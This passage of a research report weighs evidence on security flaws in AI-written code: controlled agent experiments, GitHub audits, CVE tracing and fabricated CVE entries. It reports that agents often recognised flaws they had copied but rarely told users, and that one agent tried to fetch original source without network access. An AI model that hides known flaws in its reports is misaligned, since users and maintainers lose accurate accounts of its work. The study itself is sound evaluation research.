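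The first experiment used 24 scenarios adapted from AutoBaxBench, a successor to BaxBench, each in four frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. The agent had to write a new web backend in a repository that held up to five finished applications. The backend didn't need these applications, and the prompt didn't mention them. In one condition the existing applications were secure. In another they contained flaws of classes that could also occur in the new backend, such as path traversal or SQL injection. In a third there were no existing applications. Each agent attempted every task three times in each condition, and an attempt succeeded if the backend passed all functional tests and resisted all attacks.

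The paper gives its effects with percent signs, but they are percentage points, according to the caption of the main results chart. If an agent succeeded in 60% of attempts without neighbours, a fall of 3.4 percentage points would lower its success rate to 56.6%, while a relative fall of 3.4% would lower it to about 58%.

| Agent | Change with insecure neighbours (points) | Change with secure neighbours (points) | Gap between the two |
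|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

(The values marked "about" follow from the published averages and gaps.)

The harm from insecure neighbours is small. For Opus 5, the change amounts to about six programs out of 288 attempts per condition. Two other results make chance a less likely explanation. When the prompt asked agents to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, in both directions and for all three agents. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new program made little consistent difference, so the agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

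The second experiment used real projects in C and C++, languages in which a program can read or write memory it shouldn't. Sun and colleagues started from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known flaws of this type. They looked for flaws whose fix changed a single function and that had similar code elsewhere in the project. After reviewing about 50 candidates by hand, they kept 20, from five projects including the video tool FFmpeg and the document interpreter Ghostscript. They removed the code around each flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the danger. They then made two versions of the repository, one where the similar code was secure and one where it wasn't.

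One task came from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The agent had to write code that builds a file path, and another file contained similar logic. When that file checked that the path would fit in memory, GPT-5.6 Sol included the check in its own code. When Sun and colleagues removed the check from the other file, the agent left it out.

All five agents did worse in the insecure version, by 25.0 to 49.0 percentage points (35.4 on average). GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell the most, from 91.0% to 42.0%. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were tested only in this experiment and showed the same pattern.

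The 35.4 points in the C and C++ test are the difference between secure and insecure surroundings, and the equivalent difference in the backend test is 7.8 points. Comparing the 35.4 points with the 3.4 points of the first experiment would wrongly make the effect look ten times as strong in C and C++. The remaining difference makes sense, since an agent that fills a hole in a real project has to read the surrounding code, while the backend agents could ignore it. The C and C++ tasks were also unusual by design, because each had a known flaw and similar code nearby to copy from.

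The C and C++ scoring is also less strict. An attempt passed if the project built and didn't crash on one input known to trigger the original flaw. Code that didn't work properly or had a different flaw could therefore pass. These public projects may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source in half of its attempts, though it had no network access. Neither the loose check nor possible training exposure easily explains the gap, because both versions of each task used the same check and project.

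### Whether agents recognise the flaws they copy

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents about the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written when the surrounding code was insecure. In one continuation of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its work for bugs, and in a separate one they asked why it had written the code that way. On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, and in 76.5% they attributed their choice to following similar code with the same kind of flaw.

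| Agent | Identified the flaw on review | Cited similar flawed code | Warned without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

A lack of security knowledge therefore explains only a minority of these flaws. The agents could usually find the mistake when asked, but they rarely mentioned it in their final message to the user. A review step after writing looks promising, but the test doesn't show how well it would work in practice, because Sun and colleagues questioned only agents whose code was vulnerable. An agent that also reported bugs in sound code would create extra work for maintainers.

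The agents' explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because a model's account of why it did something can be a plausible story produced afterwards. These explanations are more believable because they agree with what happened when the researchers changed the nearby code.

### The effect of security instructions

Programmers can also ask for secure code in the prompt. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence that told the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. In backend tasks without neighbouring code, the sentence substantially raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure for all three agents. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 91% to 100% when the surrounding code was secure and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. The gain was larger in the insecure setting, but a gap of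 32 percentage points remained between the two.

They also tried warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code. In the C and C++ tasks, the warning narrowed the gap for all five agents compared with no instruction. It worked better than the general reminder for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and less well for the other three. With either instruction, the gaps were between 11 and 32 points. In the backend tasks, the warning brought Opus 5 back to its score without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, which suggests that the agents relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the flawed parts.

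Telling agents to follow the repository's structure and style had the opposite effect. It doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure backend neighbours, from 4.5 to 9.0 points, and widened the C and C++ gaps to between 39 and 55 points. The request is realistic, because open-source maintainers often want contributors to match the existing style. In a project with old flaws, it can make an agent more likely to repeat them, which matters for how the total number of flaws grows.

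### Why these rates do not apply to ordinary commits

Veracode's October average implies a failure rate of 38% on tasks selected to have both a secure and an insecure solution. Many commits involve no such choice, because they correct documentation, rename a variable or add a test, so the figure doesn't measure the share of AI-written commits that contain a vulnerability.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 commits, and 50 of them each include one task like Veracode's. If the agent fails 38% of those tasks, it adds 19 vulnerabilities, and 1.9% of its commits are vulnerable. If 200 commits include such a task, 7.6% are vulnerable. The controlled test measures the 38% failure rate but not how many commits include such tasks, which differs from project to project.

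The 38% depends on the mix of tasks. Based on the October breakdown, a test of only SQL injection and weak cryptography would have a failure rate of about 14%, and a test of only cross-site scripting and log injection would have a rate of about 85%. Veracode weights all four classes equally, but nothing suggests that tasks of each kind are equally common in real projects.

Other differences could make the rate of vulnerabilities in released code lower or higher than in controlled tests. It could be lower because, in a real project, the agent may run tests, a scanner may flag the mistake and a maintainer may reject the change. It could be higher because a large commit can contain several risky tasks, and real code has many classes of flaw that the controlled tests leave out.

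The recent tests also lack a human baseline. Veracode, BaxBench and Sun and colleagues compare models or conditions with one another but don't give programmers the same tasks. The tests are better evidence of what changes a model's flaw rate, such as a security reminder or the quality of nearby code, than of the rate in ordinary work. To estimate that rate, researchers have to examine the code that projects accepted.

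## Audits of AI-written code in public repositories

Seven audits from 2023 to 2026 identified AI-written code on GitHub and checked it for flaws. They found flaws in 1.7% to 91% of what they examined. Much of that range comes from measuring different units, since 1.7% is a share of commits and 91% is a share of whole applications. Only three of the seven also measured human-written code, and their results conflict on which is safer.

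### Snippets and files that credit an AI tool

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, searched for Python and JavaScript code whose comments or project description credited a completion tool. They kept 733 snippets, 672 of them from Copilot and most written in 2022 and 2023. They scanned each one with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and with either Bandit (for Python) or ESLint (for JavaScript). Two of the researchers then read the warnings and discarded false positives and warnings about code the AI had not written. In a 2025 revision of the paper, 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones had at least one weakness.

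A "snippet" in this audit is often a whole file. More than half of the snippets came from projects whose developers said an AI tool had written everything, and the team counted each file in those projects as one snippet. Most of the projects were small and little known. The hand check confirmed that weaknesses were present but did not establish whether anyone could exploit them. The most common weakness, insufficiently random numbers, made up 18% of the findings. It is dangerous in code that generates passwords but usually harmless in a game, and 16% of the Python files were for games.

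*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* scans a larger set of files with CodeQL alone. Schreiber and Tippe found the files in February 2024 by searching for comments that credit an AI tool. After they removed duplicates, text documents and files in other programming languages, 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript remained. They then dropped 586 in which the search words were not in a comment. Of the 7,117 left, 861 (12.1%) had at least one weakness that CodeQL recognises. About 95% of the files in these three languages were attributed to ChatGPT, so the audit mostly measures code from ChatGPT's first fifteen months. The 91.5% given in the paper's abstract is the tool's share of a wider set in ten languages.

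When a comment in a file credited an AI tool, Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below it as AI-written. The first flaw was typically 43 lines below the comment, and 121 lines on average, so some flaws were probably in code that a person had written.

For Python, this audit's flaw rate is 16% to 19%, depending on the tool, well below the 29.5% that Fu and colleagues found. Both teams used the same set of CodeQL rules, but Fu and colleagues also ran a second scanner, Bandit, and counted a snippet as weak if either scanner found something. They found 387 weaknesses in their Python code in all, and Bandit reported 235 issues there, so the second scanner may explain much of the gap.

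Neither audit is a good basis for ranking the tools. Schreiber and Tippe rate Copilot as safer than ChatGPT for Python, reporting one flaw per 1,739 lines for Copilot and one per 399 for ChatGPT. But dividing their published totals reverses the order, giving one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT.

### Flaws per thousand lines

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, also searched for comments crediting any of eleven AI tools, up to the end of 2025, but added a human baseline. They compared 19,816 files credited to AI, mainly to ChatGPT, with about 36,500 human-written files in the same language and of similar length, from the same repositories. They counted CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines to adjust for file length.

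| Security alerts per 1,000 lines | AI-credited files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| High | 0.934 | 0.464 |
| Medium | 0.282 | 0.182 |
| High, Python only | 0.551 | 0.453 |
| High, JavaScript only | 4.02 | 1.14 |
| High, TypeScript only | 0.078 | 0.794 |

The AI-credited files had twice as many high-severity alerts. Most of the excess must come from JavaScript, because the gaps in the other languages are small or go the other way. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations added, and CodeQL applies the same rules to both. If AI tools simply wrote riskier web code than people do, the AI-credited files should have more alerts in both languages. The opposite results suggest that the mix of files matters a great deal, for example because a few contain many alerts.

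These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. In a revised version, Mao and colleagues count only the function or file that the comment refers to as AI-written. They take the human code from before each project's first AI-credited commit, which lowers the risk that AI wrote some of it. They now conclude that AI and human code differ little on more than 50 measures, although the security results still vary by language.

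*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) had a much better record of who wrote which code. The developers it studied had installed a tool that logs each coding-agent session and notes which of the committed lines the agent wrote. The data cover almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 public repositories over the eight months to September 2026, and about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code. The team ran Semgrep, another static analysis tool, on the code before and after each commit and counted the new findings.

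| Who wrote the committed lines | Share of sessions | New findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 25% | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent | 34% | 0.15 |
| The agent, at least 99% of them | 41% | 0.47 |

Sessions of the last kind, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, had almost four times as many findings per line as sessions in which the developer wrote everything. The middle row suggests that agents' lines are not four times as likely to be flawed wherever they appear. If they were, the rate of 0.15 would mean that agents wrote less than a tenth of the lines in the mixed sessions, but the paper's averages suggest a share closer to 40%. The excess seems to arise when developers hand over the whole job. They may check the result less carefully or hand over riskier work, such as a new web application. The comparison does not hold the project or the task constant.

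### Commits and pull requests

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* is the largest of the seven audits. It covers 302,579 commits with an explicit AI trace, made up to March 2026 in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. Claude and Copilot made most of the commits, and almost half of the commits were less than three months old at the time of the audit. The team ran Semgrep on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted a security issue as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

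By this method, 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of those examined, introduced 22,687 security issues. Two Semgrep rules, one about how code builds file paths and one about unsafe format strings, account for 59% of the issues. Not every match is exploitable, but some issues were clearly serious. For example, Copilot added a function to Microsoft's data-formulator that put a table name supplied by the user directly into an SQL command, and the mistake remained for several weeks until a maintainer rewrote the code.

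The team checked 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% to be real. This check gives little evidence about the accuracy of the security findings, because the sample covered all types of issue. Most issues only make code harder to maintain, and 4.7% are security issues, so a proportional sample would include about five. The team deliberately left out a human baseline because commits without an AI trace may also contain AI-written code.

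*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. Only 8,933 of these pull requests contained code in the three languages that Kraishan could scan. The scan searched the added lines for text patterns typical of eight classes of weakness. Kraishan calls a match a security smell, because the pattern often accompanies a vulnerability but doesn't prove one. An early version of the path traversal pattern also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that class about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

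A smell appeared in 2.9% of the scanned pull requests from agents and 4.6% of those from people. Passwords and keys written into the code account for most of the gap, appearing in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. When pull requests were grouped by size, agents did better only among the largest, and the other four groups showed no difference.

The average also combines widely different rates, from 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's changes were far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, which gave smells more places to occur. If smells were spread evenly over the lines, changes more than nine times as long would contain one much more than twice as often. Kraishan also compared smells per line, and Claude Code was only slightly above the human level. But over 90% of pull requests have no smell at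 all, so that comparison mostly separates those with a smell from those without, and size still influences the result. The 9.5% is based on only about 23 pull requests.

Codex opened 59% of the agent pull requests that were scanned, so the overall figure of 2.9% mostly reflects Codex in the first half of 2025. Claude Code has since become the most visible agent on GitHub, so the overall figure for today's mix of agents could be quite different.

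The human baseline is also only partly matched to the agent sample. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects in which agents were also active, but the comparisons include agents' pull requests from other projects as well as the 9,750 from those 810. The scan also included pull requests that maintainers never merged, so the smell rates cover code that agents and people proposed, not only code that projects accepted.

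Kraishan's review data cover only agents' pull requests, so they can't show whether maintainers check agents' work more or less carefully than people's. For Codex, the data cover just 5.4% of its pull requests. Copilot's pull requests received the most reviews, averaging 3.6 by people and 4.0 by automated reviewers. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, perhaps because they were so large. Their median wait was 12.6 hours, compared with one to four hours for the other agents' pull requests.

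### Whole applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited programs built almost entirely by AI agents. They searched for repositories that used Claude Code or Lovable, a service for building applications, and kept applications in which an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. Of the 9,041 that qualified, 984 were web applications running on the public internet, and the team picked 200 of these at random.

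Four AI audits of each of the 200 applications, using two agents and two sets of security instructions, found 2,125 distinct possible flaws in total. Another agent tried to confirm each one, partly by sending harmless test requests to the running application, and two of the researchers then reviewed those it had not ruled out. They accepted 1,186 (56% of the 2,125). Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one accepted flaw, and the researchers rated two thirds of the accepted flaws high or critical in severity.

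Missing or incomplete permission checks were the most common type of flaw, at 29%. More than half of all flaws broke a security rule that the user's request had not stated, such as cleaning up outside input before using it. Another 9% arose when an agent added a protection in one place but not in others. In one application, an agent wrote a check for new parts of the program but left eleven older functions open to anyone.

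Larger applications had more flaws but fewer per line. The average rose from 2.1 flaws in applications of up to 5,000 lines to 12.4 in those over 20,000, while the number per 1,000 lines fell from 0.85 to 0.22. Large applications may contain more routine code with little opportunity for security mistakes, or the auditors may have missed more flaws in them.

Deng and colleagues then tested whether newer models would make the same mistakes. They recreated the situations that had led to 70 of the flaws and gave the tasks to three GPT-5.6 models. The middle model, Terra, and the strongest, Sol, each reintroduced the flaw in 26% of attempts, while the weakest, Luna, did so in 40%. When the team told Terra that the code should be ready for production, its rate fell to 11%, but a more detailed technical request raised it to 46%. Judging by their logs, the agents seem to have followed detailed instructions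 more literally and used less judgement of their own. These rates apply to situations in which an agent had already failed once, so they would overstate the rate in ordinary work.

### What happens to the flaws afterwards

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* also found that 22.7% of 464,900 issues were still present in the latest version of their repositories. Nearly nine in ten of the issues that AI commits introduced concern maintainability, so the share of security issues that remain may be different.

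| Time since the AI commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

These figures fit a pattern in which projects remove most issues early and leave the rest alone, though the age groups also come from different projects and tools. If projects removed issues at a steady pace, fewer of the old ones would remain. Some of the remaining issues may be false alarms, which nobody has a reason to fix. Issues count as resolved even if they disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the file.

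The true survival rate could be considerably higher. The team checked 99 of these results by hand, and its published accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 issues had survived, about twice the overall rate. One possible reason is that a few very large commits added many issues that soon disappeared, which would lower the overall rate but affect the sample less.

AI commits also removed old security issues, about one for every 1.5 they introduced, so the 22,687 new issues amount to a net increase of roughly 7,500. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related pull requests from agents and found that even some of these introduced weaknesses such as path traversal.

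Reverts, in which a project undoes a change, are another measure of what happens after merging. Kraishan found a revert within 90 days for 11.5% of merged human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. Khosravani and Mockus report far lower rates for individual commits. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than human ones. They reverted 1.38% of commits from OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often than human ones. Kraishan's rates may be higher because he counted any revert that touched the pull request's most-changed file, including reverts of other people's work.

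A low revert rate is weak evidence of security, because people revert changes when they notice a problem, and nobody has yet noticed a latent vulnerability. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compares repositories before and after they adopted coding agents and finds no broad decline in quality. This is weak evidence of security for the same reason, since the paper measures bug fixes, tests and automatic checks. Bug-fix commits rose by 13.3% at first, but the increase could be due to chance.

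Mao and colleagues found that developers returned to AI-credited code more often than to human code over the following 90 days. But the human commits in that comparison changed an average of 345 files each, so they look more like bulk imports than everyday programming.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Main tools and period | Unit | How it found flaws | AI-written code | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
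| Fu and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Snippet or file | Two scanners, checked by hand | 29.5% Python, 24.2% JavaScript | None |
| Schreiber and Tippe | ChatGPT, to February 2024 | File | CodeQL | 12.1% | None |
| Mao and colleagues | ChatGPT, to December 2025 | 1,000 lines | CodeQL, high-severity alerts | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, to September 2026 | 1,000 committed lines | Semgrep | 0.47 (agent alone), 0.15 (mixed) | 0.12 |
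| *Debt Behind the AI Boom* | Claude and Copilot, to March 2026 | Commit | Semgrep | 1.7% | None |
| Kraishan | Codex, December 2024 to July 2025 | Pull request | Text patterns | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | Claude Code and Lovable, to 2026 | Running application | AI audits, confirmed by people | 91% | None |

The unit of counting has the largest effect on the reported rate. The applications that Deng and colleagues audited averaged 0.41 confirmed flaws per 1,000 lines. If the flaws were spread evenly, a 100-line change would have about a 4% chance of containing one, and a 50-line change about 2%. An auditor could therefore report a rate of 91% for this code by counting applications, or 2% by counting 50-line changes.

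Detection methods also differ in which flaws they look for. Pattern matching raises false alarms, and it misses flaws caused by missing code. The most common problem in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited was a missing permission check, which leaves no suspicious line to match. A low rate from pattern matching and a high rate from a full audit can therefore both be accurate for the same program.

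Projects differ in how much checking they do. Kraishan's study and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* cover repositories with at least 100 stars, where maintainers are more likely to review changes before merging them. The vibe-coded applications had a median of about eight days between first and last commit, which left little time for review. Popular projects may also give agents safer work, so their lower rates may not be due to better checking.

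The way researchers identify AI-written code determines whose code they see. Three of the audits rely on programmers who credited a tool in a comment, and Schreiber and Tippe suggest that these may often be students or less experienced developers. Agents usually leave a mark automatically, so audits of commits and pull requests include people who would not write such a comment. The developers in *SWE-chat* agreed to publish their sessions, so they are probably unusually enthusiastic early users. Classifiers avoid this self-selection but mislabel some code, as the study by Wang and colleagues showed.

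Agents and people may also do different work within the same project. Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code's commit messages contain bug-fix terms 1.32 times as often as human ones, and a bug fix usually adds less new code than a feature does.

The age of the tools also matters, but the table can't show a trend. The figures fall from 29.5% for Copilot in 2022 and 2023 to 1.7% for commits up to 2026, but the unit also changes from whole files to single commits. No audit applied the same method to successive generations of tools.

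### Whether AI-written code is worse than people's

The strongest evidence that AI-written code is worse comes from Baumann and colleagues. Their data are recent and identify the author of each line. Code fully delegated to AI had almost four times as many findings as the developers' own. Mao and colleagues matched their files more closely, by project, language and length, and found twice as many high-severity alerts in the AI-credited code. That result is harder to apply to current tools, because most of the AI-credited code came from ChatGPT, and JavaScript accounted for most of the difference.

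Kraishan's results support the view that agents are no worse than people when they contribute to established projects. They are weaker evidence that agents are better, since the difference depends on the largest pull requests and on one type of mistake. The mixed sessions in *SWE-chat* lead to a similar conclusion, with 0.15 findings per 1,000 lines against 0.12 for developers alone. Kraishan's data are inconclusive for Claude Code because the sample is small and the changes are much larger than the human ones.

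The other four audits cannot show whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code, because they have no human baseline. The finding that 91% of vibe-coded applications are vulnerable is a good reason to check such an application before using it, but nobody has tested 200 comparable human-built applications the same way. The recent laboratory tests have no human baseline either.

Agents may do about as well as people when someone reviews or shares the work, and worse when nobody does, which would explain why the three comparisons between them differ. The audits cannot confirm this, because the amount of supervision varies with the kind of project and task. All three also count alerts or text patterns, most of which nobody has confirmed as vulnerabilities. Researchers can study confirmed flaws by starting from published CVEs and tracing each one back to the commit that introduced it.

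## Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI-written commits

SSLab, a security lab at Georgia Tech, started the public tracker *Vibe Security Radar* in May 2025. It automatically searches for published vulnerabilities caused by AI-written commits. By 24 March 2026 it had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, about 0.7% of those with a repair to trace. These cases are stronger evidence than scanner alerts because each flaw was reported and repaired. But the total is only weak evidence of how often AI-written code is vulnerable.

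### From an advisory to the commit that caused the flaw

The tracker starts from advisories, public notices that describe a vulnerability and the versions it affects. Many have a CVE identifier, while some have only a number from another database, such as GitHub's. The method page of the Vibe Security Radar describes the steps. For an advisory about the web-server package that returned private files, they would run as follows:

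1. The software looks for a link to the commit that repaired the flaw. If it finds none, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's identifier.
2. A language model picks out the repaired files that matter for security, since a repair often includes unrelated changes. The software then runs git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line. If the repair altered the line that opens the requested file, git blame leads to the commit in which the contributor added that line.
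3. The software checks that commit for marks of 40 AI tools, such as commit trailers and agents' email addresses. It ignores ordinary automation, such as the Dependabot service that updates dependencies.
4. If the commit has an AI mark, a language model judges whether it introduced the flaw or merely touched the same file.

If a maintainer squash-merged the pull request, the software also asks GitHub for the original commits.

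Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of the first screening at about 80%, which would mean that about one in five cases it passes is wrong. An AI agent then investigates each remaining case, using up to 50 commands on the repository, and decides whether AI-written code helped cause the flaw. The lab gives no error rate for these verdicts. The test is also broad, because a flaw can count even if a person wrote part of the faulty code.

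One traced vulnerability is in MyTube, an open-source video application. People could gain administrator access by registering a passkey, a sign-in key stored on a phone or computer, without logging in first. The tracker lists Claude Code as the source of the faulty code and the flaw's severity as high. The mistake resembles the missing permission checks that Deng and colleagues often found in vibe-coded applications.

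### What the 0.7% measures

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the tracker counted 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. About 18 cases from 2025 brought the total to 74. The latest total, 78, comes from a scan of 46,831 advisories, of which 24% had a fix to trace. That scan runs only to 24 March, so the March count probably leaves out the last week of the month, and the total leaves out most of 2026.

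The 78 cases are 0.69% of the roughly 11,240 traceable advisories (24% of 46,831). About one in 140 published vulnerabilities with a public repair led back to a commit that carried an AI mark and that a language model judged to have helped cause the flaw. The other 76% of advisories include flaws in closed-source products and flaws without a public repair. Nobody knows whether AI's share is the same among them.

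The 0.7% is not the share of AI-marked commits that introduced a vulnerability. To calculate that share, a researcher would also need the total number of AI-marked commits in the same projects, which the tracker doesn't count.

The 0.7% is well below AI's marked share of all public commits, which was about 5% in March 2026. This gap doesn't show that AI-written code is safer than people's, because vulnerabilities often become public years after someone introduces them. Suppose AI tools write 5% of this year's commits, wrote none in earlier years and make as many mistakes per commit as people do. If a tenth of the vulnerabilities published this year are in code written this year, AI tools caused 5% of that tenth, or 0.5% of the total, even though their code is as flawed as people's.

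This delay is much shorter for repairs, because the commit that repairs a newly published flaw is usually recent. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched the commits that GitHub's reviewed advisories link to and treated them as repairs. By September 2026, 448 advisories had a linked commit that credited an AI tool. These advisories don't belong in a count of flaws that AI caused, because AI helped repair the flaw, which a person or another tool may have introduced.

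Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 39 of the tracker's first 74 cases (53%) were of high or critical severity. The share was also 53% among the advisories that Segal and colleagues linked to AI tools, whether or not AI had caused the flaws. The tracker's severity figures therefore give little reason to think that AI-written flaws are unusually dangerous.

### The estimate of 400 to 700 cases

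Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number of cases was probably five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. Some undercount is certain because not all AI-written code is labelled as such, but the size of the multiple is much less certain.

Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. It had more than 300 advisories at the time, and Zhao said that its developers relied heavily on AI but had removed most of the traces. The team could confirm only about 20 cases. The true number would be five to ten times that if AI tools caused between a third and two thirds of the 300 flaws, and fifteen times if they caused all of them. But heavy use of AI in a project doesn't show that AI wrote any particular faulty line, and Zhao didn't estimate how many of the 300 flaws it had caused.

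OpenClaw is also a poor guide to other projects, because its developers may have removed far more marks than most do. If the 20 cases are among the 74 that the team had confirmed by then, the other projects account for about 54. Counting all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws would bring the total to about 354, close to the bottom of Zhao's range, even with no more cases elsewhere. To reach 700, the other projects would need about 400 cases, more than seven times the number confirmed there, and OpenClaw's figures are not evidence for that.

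Even an accurate multiple would leave out latent vulnerabilities and the many flaws that, as Zhao noted, never receive a public identifier.

### Missing marks and wrong commits

Of the ten newest cases on the tracker's page, eight involve Claude Code and two involve Devin. Zhao attributes Claude Code's lead mostly to the signature it leaves on commits. The counts therefore can't be used to rank tools by safety, since a tool whose commits carry no marks would have no cases however bad its code was. Segal and colleagues also had to discard 29 advisories because the supposed AI mark was a person's name.

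Line tracing introduces different errors because git blame shows only who last changed a line. If an agent reformats an old, flawed line, the trace can end at the agent's commit even though a person made the mistake years earlier. The reverse happens when a person reformats a flawed line that an agent wrote.

Some repairs, such as adding a missing permission check, don't change or delete any old line that could be traced back to an earlier commit. This could affect AI-written code in particular, because agents often leave such checks out. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates a repository's history instead of relying mainly on git blame. The agent raised recall, the share of bug-causing commits found, by up to 300% in cases where the cause and the repair were in different files, so older methods evidently miss many of those commits.

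The tracker's language-model check can correct only some of these errors. It examines cases that line tracing has already linked to an AI-marked commit, so it can discard a false case but can't recover one that the tracing missed. This supports Georgia Tech SSLab's view that its count is too low. However, the lab also calls the numbers "a strict lower bound", which would be true only if every listed case were correct, and it warns that the results may contain errors.

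The team plans to look for AI-written code by its style, which would bring in code that carries no marks of AI use. Even a very good classifier could add as many false cases as the tracker now has cases in total. If each of the 11,240 traceable advisories led to one human-written file, Xu and colleagues' detector would wrongly flag 62 to 91 of those files at its false-alarm rate of 0.55% to 0.81%. The team would need another way to check that an AI wrote each flagged file, since using a model to confirm that the file caused the flaw doesn't establish who wrote it.

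### Why the monthly count rose

The rise from 6 cases in January to 35 in March could reflect growing use of AI tools rather than a change in how often AI-written code is vulnerable. Over a longer period, the count rose about sevenfold, from about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 (fewer than three a month) to 56 in the first three months of 2026 (almost nineteen a month). In Nesbitt's data on the most-depended-on packages, the share of commits with an AI mark rose about eightfold, from 0.5% in August 2025 to 4.1% in the first half of 2026. Growth in use was therefore large enough to account for the whole increase, though the comparison is approximate because the tracker found its cases in other projects.

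More searching also produces more cases, sometimes many more. Emberson (2026) reports in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 3.5 times as many severe CVEs in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

The totals are small enough for a single project to shape the trend. Five of the ten newest cases on the tracker's page are in OpenClaw. If all of OpenClaw's 20 or so confirmed cases fell in February and March, they would make up about 40% of the 50 cases in those two months. OpenClaw's cases could reflect the habits of one group of developers and the attention security researchers paid to a popular new program.

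The count also gives every case the same weight, whether it is the MyTube flaw or one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that other products include. The wolfSSL flaw is harder to exploit, since an attacker needs physical access to the device, but it may be present in far more products.

### Invented CVE entries

Tracing assumes that an advisory describes a real flaw, and some don't. In July 2026 the security company JFrog examined 55 advisories that one GitHub account had published. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that 54 were fabricated and that the other contained a real bug with unverified details. Many were about SQLite, a small database that a great many programs include.

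Berger compared six of the SQLite entries with the program's source code and ran the supplied test inputs on the official versions. One entry placed the flaw in a function that was missing from the version it named, because SQLite's developers added the function only in 2025. Another cited line 3,555 of a file that was 2,706 lines long. None of the inputs caused the reported crash. Even so, two of the entries had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

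The evidence that these entries were false is stronger than the evidence that an AI wrote them. Berger relied on GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, to identify them as AI-written, and such detectors make mistakes. His conclusion is still plausible because the entries cite invented functions and line numbers, a kind of error language models make.

The entries got through because almost nobody checks such claims before they receive an identifier. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most other authorities that assign CVEs for other people's software trust the person who makes the request, often because they lack the money, software or details to reproduce the flaw. Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the project about the entries. MITRE appears to have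 rejected the whole batch on 31 July, after complaints from several sources. SQLite could take control by becoming a CVE authority for its own code, but Hipp considers the process too burdensome.

Invented entries should rarely appear among the tracker's AI-linked cases, because a flaw that never existed normally has no repair to trace. But they enlarge the pool of advisories that the tracker scans, which is a reason to use the AI-linked share of traceable advisories (0.7%) rather than the share of all advisories (78 of 46,831, or 0.17%). Simply counting the CVE entries for one product doesn't filter out invented ones, and dozens of false entries for SQLite appeared within a few days.

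## How a low flaw rate becomes a large stock of flaws

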